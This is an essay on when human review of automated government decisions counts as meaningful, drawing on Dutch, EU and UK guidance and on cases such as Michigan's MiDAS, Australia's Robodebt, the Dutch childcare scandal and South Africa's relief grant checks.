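- **Technology and design:** how do the screen and the order of information influence them?
- **Process:** when do they step in, how long do they have, and can they overrule the system?
- **Governance:** who trains the officials, tests the arrangement and answers for it?

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft on which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens consulted that March, warns against treating its questions as a checklist, because not all of them fit every process.

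The following month, the authority gave a short version of its test in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax office. Human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, not the computer's, determines the consequences. The tax office was using more than 100 tools to pick out cases for extra attention, and it reported human intervention for over three quarters of them. The authority told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders an official, the decision may still count as solely automated.

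### Seeing the file before the figure

An official needs all the information that bears on the award, including anything the claimant wants to add. In the Dutch draft, a fraud system flags an amount as suspiciously large when a person would see that a comma was misplaced. Another system misinterprets an address field that is empty because the person's home is protected. An official who sees only the data the software used can check its sums, but can't discover that the claimant's daughter has moved abroad.

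More information isn't always better. Hundreds of data points can overwhelm an official, and a call to ask for more details can distress the claimant. A risk score of 0.5 also helps little unless the official knows what it measures and how other people score.

Some organisations that answered the Dutch consultation went further, saying that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. That seems too strong for home care. An official can judge what a claimant needs without knowing how a language model arrived at 28 hours. But the official can't work out why their own figure differs from the model's, and so can't tell which to trust.

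The order of information matters because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. The draft describes an interviewer who thinks a job applicant lacks leadership, then learns that an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 for it. The interviewer may start to doubt a judgement that they can't express as precisely. An official who sees a figure of 28 hours but wants to award 36 has the same difficulty.

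The remedy is for the official to record a figure before the system shows its own. The Dutch draft suggests this for several decisions, to test whether officials have enough room for judgement. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights set a standard in September 2026 that seems to require it for every decision. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises the committee's finding that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" is not enough, and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Officials can't choose to forget a number, so the surest way to keep it from shaping their view is to hide it until they have formed one.

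If the official must read the whole file and write down a figure before seeing the system's, the software no longer saves most of the time it was meant to save. The system then works as a second opinion. If the official has written 36 and the system shows 28, the official checks the file again. The agency should keep both figures along with the final award, so it can see how often officials move toward the system's figure and whether they found anything in the file that justified the change.

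The committee's finding isn't law. The government's two-month deadline to respond has passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Time and training

The Dutch authority asks whether staff have to get through a certain number of files a day. It sets no minimum time per file, because the right amount depends on the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is more specific. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and breaks for people who handle emotionally demanding cases. An inspector can check a workload limit far more easily than a promise of "enough time". An agency could set the limit by timing experienced officials on a sample of files without the system's help.

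Officials also need to know how the system behaves. Under the Dutch draft, training should cover which facts matter most to the output, how changing one of them affects the output, and how often the output is wrong. An agency that has checked its system's reliability, as the *Tameside* duty may require, will already have some of these answers. Trainers shouldn't present the software as infallible or teach staff to adjust decisions to suit the organisation. In one of the draft's examples, a firm that handles insurance claims tells both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to favour policyholders too often. Those assessors would correct very little, because they share the software's bias against policyholders.

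The official must also be able to decide the case without the system. The EDPS suggests testing this periodically and re-evaluating the whole oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. The Dutch draft proposes using a team if no single person knows enough about both home care and the software.

Expertise at the design stage doesn't replace any of this. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, considers employers who score job applicants automatically. It says that even if managers and psychologists helped design the scoring, that isn't by itself meaningful involvement in a particular applicant's score.

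### Freedom to disagree

An official may have the formal power to change a figure but no practical way to do it. The Dutch draft gives the example of a manager who gets an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person. But nobody has shown the manager how to correct the system. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available.

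Fear can keep staff from overriding a system just as the lack of an override button can. Polish job centres told staff in a handbook that the profiling system recorded every change. A trainer who had helped design the system warned them not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Dutch draft cites this as one reason staff so rarely made corrections.

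The agency can't stop keeping records, because it needs them to find careless officials and a faulty system. It can record and examine acceptances as closely as changes. The EDPS suggests auditing a fixed share of decisions, such as 10 per cent, including both good and bad outcomes. After a failure, the agency should look for the underlying cause instead of a scapegoat. An official who wrongly raises one award to 36 hours may need feedback, but it is a bigger problem if an official has signed 500 awards in a row without opening a file. Poland's approach would never have identified the second official.

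Officials should also give their own reasons, whether they accept the figure or change it. "28 hours, because the system found moderate need" explains why the official trusted the system, but not why this claimant needs 28 hours. A useful reason includes a fact from the file or the visit, for example that she can stand but can't manage the stairs. Since a language model can write a sentence like that, a supervisor should sometimes ask officials to explain an award aloud.

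An Austrian court has considered several of these conditions together. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, lists the controls that counted against treating a system's decisions as solely automated. They included training in independent assessment, routine scrutiny of results, record-keeping and a right to independent review. Advisers also discussed the results with the people concerned. This may be the most useful control, because an official who has to explain a figure of 28 hours to the claimant will want a better reason than that the system produced it.

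For decisions with the most serious effects, the EDPS recommends that at least two people check the case independently, with a set procedure for resolving disagreements. An agency could reserve these independent checks for large cuts in care, since they at least double the work.

### Green's objection

Green doubts that human review deserves the trust legislators place in it, because people can't reliably do the checking. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and when they cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually express reservations.

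He thinks unreliable review does more harm than wasting officials' time. An agency could never defend letting faulty software cut people's care on its own, but it can defend the same software if an official reviews its decisions. If the cuts are wrong, the vendor and the managers can blame the official, who chose neither the software nor the number of files to review each day. The EDPS, which shares part of this concern, advises against deploying a system at all if people must frequently intervene to prevent harm.

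Green would make the agency prove its case before it starts, in two stages:

1. The agency explains in writing why an algorithm suits this decision. It must show evidence that the algorithm improves officials' decisions and that any human oversight it proposes is effective. If it can't, it may not bring the algorithm into the decision.
2. The agency publishes the justification, and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

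In home care, the agency would have to publish its tests that use deliberate errors, and claimants could object before any of them lost an hour of care. The people who chose the system would be responsible for it. Similarly, the Joint Committee wants systems that pose a high risk to human rights to require approval before anyone can supply or use them. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee also wants a regulator that could take systems off the market. Green's second stage is more demanding, because the agency would also have to persuade the public.

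People approve a system on its general record, so they can overlook its failures for a small group. A system that serves 9,970 claimants well can fail 30 with a rare condition, and those 30 may be too few and too ill to make themselves heard at a public meeting. The system may also change after the vote, so approval would have to lapse with each major update.

Approval given in advance also can't take account of the daughter who moved abroad last week. Somebody has to look at the claimant's own circumstances, as the teams in the child protection trial did. Green's rule allows for such teams, because he objects to oversight only when it is assumed to work without evidence. Officials who read files are also well placed to notice a fault that affects many people. The Dutch draft gives the example of an assessor who realises that the system flags people with a certain level of education too often.

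So Green gives a legislature good reason to demand evidence first, but a weaker reason to give up individual review. If the evidence shows that a system is unsuitable, careful officials shouldn't have to keep correcting its mistakes.

### Appeals

Article 22 still covers awards made by software when officials review only those that people contest, because the review comes after the decision, as it did with Uber's drivers. This arrangement might seem cheaper, but it leaves the claimant without enough care while she waits for the review.

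Aziz Huq adds that appeals can raise the total error rate if most of the people who bring them are well off. Suppose a system decides 1,000 awards and gets 100 wrong. Then 200 claimants appeal, and officials who are right 80 per cent of the time decide their awards afresh. If the 200 differ from other claimants only in money and confidence, their awards are no more likely to be wrong, so about 20 are. The officials correct 16 of those 20 but wrongly change 36 of the 180 that were right. There are now 120 wrong awards instead of 100, including the original 80 among people who didn't appeal.

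The result depends on who appeals. If people mostly appeal when they know of a real mistake, 60 of the 200 contested awards might be wrong. The officials would then correct 48 of them but wrongly change 28 correct ones, and the total number of errors would fall to 80. With officials this accurate, appeals reduce errors only if more than a fifth of the contested awards are wrong.

A simple count of errors also doesn't show whether the awards were too high or too low. People appeal against awards that are too low, so the new errors will mostly be awards that are too high. An unneeded hour of care does less harm than a missing one. But if the budget is fixed, that hour comes from somebody else, probably a person who didn't appeal.

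Abolishing appeals would leave the 20 with no remedy, so making appeals less dependent on money and confidence is better. The agency can pay for independent advisers and tell every claimant that software was involved, since people who don't know can hardly complain about it. It can also reopen a random sample of awards that nobody contested. When an appeal uncovers a fault in the system, the agency should look for everyone else the fault affected, whether or not they complained.

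### What 10,000 files cost

An agency with 10,000 files a year would need about 333 hours to spend two minutes reviewing each one, which is less than ten weeks' work for one official. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for about three full-time officials.

In two minutes, an official can check that the name and total on the award match the form, but can't read the file and reach an independent figure. The shorter review would almost certainly fail both the Dutch test and the Joint Committee's. Whether the longer review is worth the money depends on how many wrong awards it corrects. The table uses invented rates for a system that gets 1,000 of the 10,000 awards wrong.

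| Review | Hours a year | Errors fixed | Errors added | Net gain | Hours per net correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes for every file | 333 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 17 |
| 30 minutes for every file | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 400 | 12.5 |
| 30 minutes for the 2,000 most doubtful files only | 1,000 | 300 | 16 | 284 | 3.5 |

On these figures, the two-minute review takes little time per case, but it uses more of officials' time per net correction than the 30-minute review does. If the officials were slightly worse at reviewing, the agency would spend 333 hours making its awards less accurate.

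Lengthening the review from two minutes to 30 takes another 4,667 hours. If an hour of an official's time costs as much as an hour of care, the same money would give 15 people six more hours of care a week for a year. The longer review corrects 380 more awards. If a typical wrong award is off by six hours a week, the review is a much better use of the money, even though some of the corrections will be cuts. For a small one-off payment, 12.5 hours of work per correction would be far too much.

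The last row's apparent advantage over the others assumes that the agency can identify the doubtful files, and that these contain 600 of the 1,000 errors. The other 8,000 awards would have no human involvement. The ICO says that employers must apply meaningful involvement to every candidate, not just to those who score highest. An agency that reviews only some of its files would therefore need legal permission to automate the rest, and a bar like clause A would forbid that automation.

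Better software weakens the case for the 5,000-hour review. If the system gets only 200 awards wrong and officials are as skilled as before, they will fix about 100 errors and add about 109. The full review would then no longer improve accuracy, and its remaining benefit would be to give claimants somebody they can question and blame. Where the law allows automated awards, a legislature could provide that in less time by offering every claimant half an hour with an official who has the power to change the amount. If 3,000 people a year accepted, the meetings would take 1,500 hours.

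## Public benefits: who decided, and what a bar would have changed

Michigan's unemployment agency unintentionally compared automated decisions with and without human involvement. The results support requiring a person to decide, but they also show that decisions can often be wrong even when a person takes part.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided which people had obtained unemployment benefits by fraud. Using fixed rules rather than machine learning, it compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and also reviewed six years of old claims. If the reports didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS could record a finding of fraud and add a penalty of up to four times the disputed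 amount.

The agency was formally responsible for each finding. But the state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. Many people had no real chance to object until the agency was already taking their money. The attorney general's announcement, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (State of Michigan, 2022), lists wages and tax refunds among what the agency wrongly seized.

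Claimants sued in 2015, and the state began to review its findings. It acknowledged that 93 per cent were wrong where no person had reviewed them, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports. A wider review, which the agency finished in 2017, also covered findings in which staff had played some part:

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
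|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | about 85% |
| The computer, with some human involvement | 22,589 | about 44% |

The difference is large enough to suggest that the staff helped, though it doesn't measure exactly how much, because the agency hadn't assigned cases to them at random. But the staff also took part in nearly 10,000 false accusations.

A bar would probably have done more good here than in any of the other cases. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch between two records can't show. Michigan has since passed a law that bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently determine that the person acted wilfully. This is better than a rule that merely requires a human decision, because the employee has to look for evidence of wilfulness and can't comply just by confirming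 that the records don't match.

The agency first estimated that more than 40,000 people had been affected (MIRS, *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, 2024). The $20 million settlement that a judge approved in January 2024 covered only about 3,000 of them (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). Many others had received refunds after the state's own review. A claimant whom the system accused in 2013 could have waited ten years for compensation.

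### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used arithmetic that anyone could do on paper. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. The welfare agency had fortnightly figures from claimants, but the tax office could give it only what employers had reported, often as a single total for the year. The program divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the claimant's income for each one.

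Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. She reports everything correctly.

| | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each of the first 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
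| Income in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due in each of the last 13 fortnights | A$550 | A$100 |
| Total overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, so she would owe A$6,435 even though she had been honest. If her employer had told the tax office that she worked only from July to December, the program would have averaged her pay over those months and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

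The social policy professor Peter Whiteford noticed this flaw in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

Claimants could intervene by correcting the figures online. In practice, that meant finding payslips up to five years old, although the agency's website had told people to keep them for six months. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reprints the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme, which describes these obstacles. The agency left the phone number of the responsible division off its letters so that people would use the website. Only about 40 per cent of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the agency could have expected most claimants to miss the letter, ignore it or misunderstand it. By late January 2017, the agency had used averaging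 to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

This resembles an arrangement in which a figure takes effect unless an official objects, but here claimants had to object, and they had less information than the agency. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, and some claimants confirmed their yearly income without any warning that the program would average it.

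### What officials could have stopped

Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files a year in which the two sets of records differed most. They checked each file, spoke to the claimant and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The government then decided to act on 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate. A law requiring an officer to do those checks before raising a debt would therefore have prevented most of the harm, because the agency couldn't have done them on that scale.

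A law that required only a human decision might not have prevented the unlawful debts, because a person applying an unlawful formula gets the same result as a program. In 2015 the agency ran a manual version of the scheme, which Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists as the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". Staff handled the cases, but they still relied on the employer's figure to raise a debt if a claimant didn't respond. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that the agency also used a separate method called income apportionment, which spread earnings across benefit fortnights in cases where the law didn't permit it.

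The law already prohibited the averaging. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out their warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department while preparing the proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. The commission cleared four other people of corruption.

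Officials willing to hide one legal problem might also have hidden a breach of a bar, but outsiders can detect such a breach more easily. A claimant couldn't see from a debt notice that the agency had averaged her income, but if the law had required a named officer to check her file, she could have asked who the officer was.

By December 2016, newspapers were full of reports of plainly false debts. The agency paused the scheme in January 2017, but the Ombudsman concluded in April that it complied with the law. The scheme continued until September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that it did not. The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people.

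The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers reopened that settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, SBS reported, or an average of A$3,800 each. Those who want an individual assessment may have to wait until mid-2028 or later.

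The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends a consistent legal framework for automation, a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also suggests a body to audit automated decisions. One lawyer, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop", which isn't quite what it recommended. Publishing the formula would probably have ended Robodebt sooner than having a person approve every debt, since anyone who saw the formula and had worked casual shifts would have recognised the mistake.

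### Arkansas, where the formula survived

After Arkansas let software set home care hours, nurses still visited disabled people and recorded the answers to an assessment. But when they could see that someone needed more help, they had no way to award it.

The errors came out because some recipients had a legal-aid lawyer. According to a 2018 article in The Verge, the lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had affected the hours of hundreds of people, mostly by reducing them. A nurse with the power to change the figure might have noticed that one patient's hours made no sense, but would have been less likely to trace the problem to the code.

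The claimants won because the department had failed to give the public adequate notice before it adopted the algorithm, not because a machine had made the decisions. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts, finding that the claimants would suffer irreparable harm and were likely to win, according to Justia. The trial judge then ruled that the notice had been inadequate and barred the department from using the algorithm until it had made a proper rule. The department issued an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. The judge held the department in contempt of court, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

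A bar on automated awards would have been harder to get around by issuing a new rule. But it would have needed federal cooperation, because federal officials had ruled out a return to nurses' discretion. If a state law had put a nurse in charge without giving her any discretion, she would only have announced the number the automated system produced.

Arkansas replaced the system with a technically simpler one in 2019. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, reports that the new system found 30 per cent of the people in the programme ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal. A rule that kept their old hours in place during an appeal would have helped them more than a rule about who made the decision.

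### The Dutch officials who did decide

Officials made the decisions that ruined families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although the algorithm is often blamed. From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model to score claims by how likely they were to be incorrect. Unlike the systems in Michigan and Australia, the model used machine learning. One of its inputs was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. The claims with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check.

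The model therefore gave advice, and officials could approve a claim if they found nothing wrong with it. However, *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International's 2021 report, says that officials weren't told why the model had given a claim a high score. An official who knows only that a family looks suspicious will tend to keep searching until they find something.

The problems officials found were often trivial, such as a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The tax office read the law as requiring these parents to repay everything. A family that had received €12,000 and couldn't prove it had paid €400 of its own share could owe the full €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials also opened many investigations without the model, for example into every family that used a childminding agency they suspected of fraud.

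Tens of thousands of families suffered. A persistent lawyer, two journalists and two members of parliament exposed the scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. The government set minimum compensation of €30,000 for each affected parent. The data protection authority later fined the tax office €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

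A bar on automated decisions would have changed almost nothing, because a person had already decided each case. It might have helped the tax office defend itself. Two other rules could have limited the damage. One would have prohibited using nationality to choose whom to investigate. The other would have made repayment proportionate to the mistake, so that the family in the example lost closer to €400 than €12,000.

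### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults whom the pandemic had left without support. About eight million people now receive R370 a month. Applicants qualify only if their income is no more than R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) formally decides, but it relies on two automated checks. One searches for the applicant in government databases of taxpayers, students and people with unemployment insurance. The other uses the applicant's bank records to check how much money came in that month.

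The bank check doesn't distinguish income from other deposits. If a woman's brother sends her R700 to pay for their mother's medicine, the check counts the money as her income and she loses the grant. The databases may list someone as employed or studying long after that has ended.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found both checks unconstitutional. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, agreed with the government that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud. But he found that these checks excluded people entitled to the grant, and that the government kept using them to save money. SASSA itself had called the bank check "a blunt instrument" in its reports. Twala also limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, so the R700 from the brother would no longer count.

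Rejected applicants could appeal to a human tribunal, but it gave them little protection because the regulations prohibited any evidence they hadn't already submitted. The woman, for example, could not show it a message from her brother. Since the tribunal saw only what the computer had seen, it had little reason to reach a different answer. The groups that brought the case say the tribunal rejects 99 per cent of appeals, according to allAfrica.

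Nobody knows how many people the checks have wrongly excluded. The groups cited a 2021 report that put the false rejection rate at 35 per cent, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, but the report estimated this from the age of the employment data rather than counting cases.

The automated checks may not even have been the greatest obstacle. In April 2022 new regulations lowered the income limit, made applications online-only and gave the bank check priority over the databases. The court's figures allow a rough comparison:

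| | March 2022 | April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 15.8 million | 8.1 million |
| Approvals | 10.9 million | 5.6 million |
| Share approved | 69% | 69% |

Approvals fell by almost half, but the share of applications that succeeded didn't change, so most of the fall came from people who didn't apply. Some of them may have known that they no longer qualified. Others had no smartphone or no signal, and a rule that an official must decide every application would not have helped them. The court ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices as well.

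The government appealed, which normally suspends such an order. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government warned that complying could cost up to R139 billion a year, and the judges asked whether an online-only system unfairly excludes people without phones or digital skills. The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The government has postponed its plan for a permanent income support policy until the court rules.

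The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), says that automated decisions aren't inherently unlawful but need monitoring. The High Court's ruling fits that view, since it struck down two kinds of evidence but left SASSA free to automate with better ones. A legislature could set a similar limit in advance by barring both staff and automated systems from refusing or reclaiming a benefit because of income the agency has only inferred. Such a rule would have covered the South African deposits and Australia's averaged wages, including the debts staff there raised by hand.

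### The case for automatic benefits

These cases became famous because they went wrong, so we can't use them to judge how often automation fails. An official's unfair refusal of a single claimant, by contrast, rarely makes the news. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, warns against looking only at the scandals, and notes that Norway was already calculating housing benefits automatically in 1972. He argues that we should compare the dangers of machines with those of officials, who can be biased, lazy or mistaken.

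Automation can also reach people who would never fill in a form. In March 2020 the US Congress approved relief payments of up to $1,200 per adult. The tax agency already had most people's incomes and bank details, so it sent the money without asking them to apply. The first payments arrived about two weeks after Congress approved them. The US Government Accountability Office reported in June that the agency had made 160 million payments worth $269 billion by the end of May. No agency could have paid that many people in two months if it had to interview each of them first.

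About 1.1 million of the payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, went to people who had died. That is less than 1 per cent of the total, and paying a dead person by mistake does not cause anyone to go hungry. The more serious failure was that the payments risked missing living people who needed them, because an automatic benefit reaches the people in the database, who are often not the ones who need it most. People too poor to file a tax return generally had to register, and in September the tax agency wrote to about nine million people who might have missed out.

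South Africa's grant also began as a success. The government set it up within weeks of the first lockdown, and more than 16 million people benefited in the early stages. The online system allowed the state to pay people quickly, though it later excluded some people.

### Letting software grant but not refuse

On this record, a bar that covers only decisions against claimants looks like a good compromise, because software could still approve claims quickly while officials handled the refusals. In March 2023, 14 million South Africans applied for the grant and SASSA approved 8.3 million. If officials had spent five minutes on each of the other 5.7 million, enough time to ask what one deposit was for, the work would have taken 475,000 hours, or about 285 officials for a year. Reviewing every application would have taken about 700 officials.

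The rule would need to cover more than refusals, because Robodebt demanded back benefits that people had been paid years earlier. If software may grant benefits but not refuse them, an agency can approve claims generously, run a stricter program afterwards and call the difference a debt. The law should treat a demand for repayment as a refusal. It should also let an honest claimant keep money that the agency paid by mistake, or at least the part she has already spent on food and rent.

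Approval also has to lead to payment. Between 10 and 15 per cent of successful South African applicants didn't receive their grant each month, partly because of problems with bank details. The regulations also allowed SASSA to stop paying approved applicants if the year's budget ran out, although this never happened. A law could deal with both problems by treating any approved claim that is still unpaid after a fixed period, such as 14 days, as a refusal that an official must explain.

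The compromise works less well for a benefit with a fixed budget, such as the home-care agency's ten spare hours. If software gives all ten to the first claimant who qualifies, it has in effect refused the second, because the official who signs that refusal has no hours left to award.

### Who may certify a claim for food aid

For decades, the largest food-aid programme in the United States has had something close to a bar, though nobody designed it with AI in mind. States run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, with federal money. Federal law requires the staff who certify households as eligible to be employed under a merit system, which means the state hires them for competence rather than political connections. The US Department of Agriculture has long taken this to mean that contractors may scan documents and answer general questions, but merit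 staff must interview applicants and decide eligibility.

The rule has mostly restrained privatisation. A company that profits from processing claims quickly can't decide them. The rule is also easy to enforce, since an inspector can check who employs the person who certified a claim. Proving that an official relied "primarily" on a system would be harder.

But the rule mostly governs who decides, not how they decide. States already use software to calculate a household's benefit from its income, rent and size, and a caseworker then authorises the result. That is sensible when the formula is public and the facts are correct. But if a state added a fraud score to the caseworker's screen, a merit employee could authorise every refusal the score suggested and the state would still comply with the rule. A state could also argue that a law about personnel doesn't apply when no personnel are involved.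 The argument is weak, since the law is written as if somebody certifies each household, but a legislature that wants to bar automated refusals should do so explicitly.

Interviewing applicants protects them more than simply employing a person to make the decision. A caseworker who speaks to an applicant can learn that last month's pay included a one-off bonus. A rule that required caseworkers to ask about income, and allowed them to correct the figure, would prevent the kind of error that Robodebt made.

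### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada brought in software much later in the process. In 2024 it agreed to pay Google about $1.4 million for a generative AI system to help with unemployment appeals. After the referee, the official who decides the appeal, holds a hearing, the system analyses the transcript and the evidence and drafts a ruling, which the referee can edit, reject or sign. According to press reports at the time, the state expected a draft to take about five minutes instead of several hours, and promised that a person would review every draft.

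Formally, the draft is only a recommendation. The arrangement is also better than Michigan's, because the claimant can answer questions and has already spoken to the person who will decide. A claimant waiting for rent money gains a great deal if the ruling comes weeks earlier.

A referee who reads a fluent draft instead of writing the decision may miss mistakes that the writing would have revealed. Having to write down why a worker left her job, for example, may make the referee realise that the testimony doesn't support the conclusion. Suppose the worker said that she resigned after her employer cut her pay, but the draft puts the resignation first. She could lose the benefit because of that error. Courts that hear a further appeal generally accept the referee's findings of fact, so the error may never be corrected.

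Nevada could reduce this risk and still keep most of the time saved. As in home care, the referee could record a conclusion before opening the draft. If a ruling used to take three hours and now takes five minutes to draft, a referee who spent another 40 minutes checking it against the transcript would still save more than two hours. The state could also test its referees by putting deliberate errors in some drafts. A bar on automated decisions wouldn't require any of these steps, because Nevada's referees already make the decisions.

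| Case | What the software did | What people did | How many people | How the errors came to light | Likely effect of requiring an official to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, MiDAS | Found fraud when records didn't match | Nothing in most cases | Upwards of 40,000 | Lawsuits and a state review | Far fewer false findings, if officials had to establish intent |
| Australia, Robodebt | Averaged yearly income and raised debts | Staff applied the same method in an early version | About 433,000 | Claimants and the press | Large if officers had to check with employers, small if they could enter the average |
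| Arkansas, home care | Turned assessment answers into hours | Nurses recorded the answers | Hundreds from one coding error alone | A lawsuit | Small, unless nurses could change the hours |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | Chose claims for checking | Officials stopped payments and demanded repayment | Tens of thousands of families | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament | Almost none |
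| South Africa, relief grant | Checked bank deposits and databases | A tribunal heard appeals without new evidence | Up to 4.5 million, on the applicants' estimate | Rejected applicants and a lawsuit | Large for people refused over a deposit, none for those who couldn't apply online |
| United States, 2020 relief payments | Paid people from tax records | Nothing for most payments | 160 million payments | A government audit | Long delays |

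## Health care: treatment, insurance cover and therapy

Medicine separates advice from authority more sharply than most fields, because a competent adult may refuse an operation that a doctor recommends, even if refusing is likely to be fatal. An official's refusal of a benefit, by contrast, stands unless somebody reverses it. Patients also have much less control over whether an insurer pays than over whether to accept treatment.

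### What consent leaves to the patient

Suppose Ruth, who is 64, has a narrowed spinal canal and can't walk for more than ten minutes without pain. She could have surgery, steroid injections into the spine, or exercises and painkillers. Her surgeon knows far more about the likely results, but Ruth knows how much she misses her walks and how much an operation frightens her. On Raz's account, better judgement doesn't give anyone authority over a choice like this.

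Ruth has to be competent to decide, but the test is undemanding. In England, a patient passes if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her choice. An unwise choice doesn't prove that she is incompetent.

The law also protects a patient's decision by regulating the advice she gets. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), an obstetrician didn't tell a small woman with diabetes about a 9 or 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician thought that women told about the risk would choose a caesarean. The baby was severely injured. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position, or that particular patient, would probably think significant. The obstetrician's role was to advise,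 but by leaving out the risk she had in effect made the patient's choice for her.

An AI system could replace people at three points in Ruth's care. One is when she asks a chatbot, rather than her surgeon, whether to have the operation. She still decides, so the main concern is whether the chatbot tells her what she needs to know, including risks she wouldn't think to ask about.

If Ruth's surgeon passes on a system's conclusion without checking it, the system replaces the surgeon's judgement. Ruth may then agree because she trusts what she takes to be her surgeon's own opinion. Italy requires medical professionals to make the decision, but that doesn't guarantee that the surgeon would have caught a mistake, which is what matters here.

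Software can also take over the insurer's decision. Ruth and her surgeon may agree on surgery, but her right to consent only lets her refuse treatment, and she can't use it to make anyone pay. An insurer's refusal therefore needs a different justification from a doctor's advice, because it limits what treatment she can get whether or not she accepts the reasoning.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system

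In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients step by step. It simulates a panel of clinical experts, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. An "orchestrator" coordinates the panel, which chooses what to ask, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as the results arrive. The researchers ran it on simulated cases with known answers:

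| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% right | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% right | 47% |

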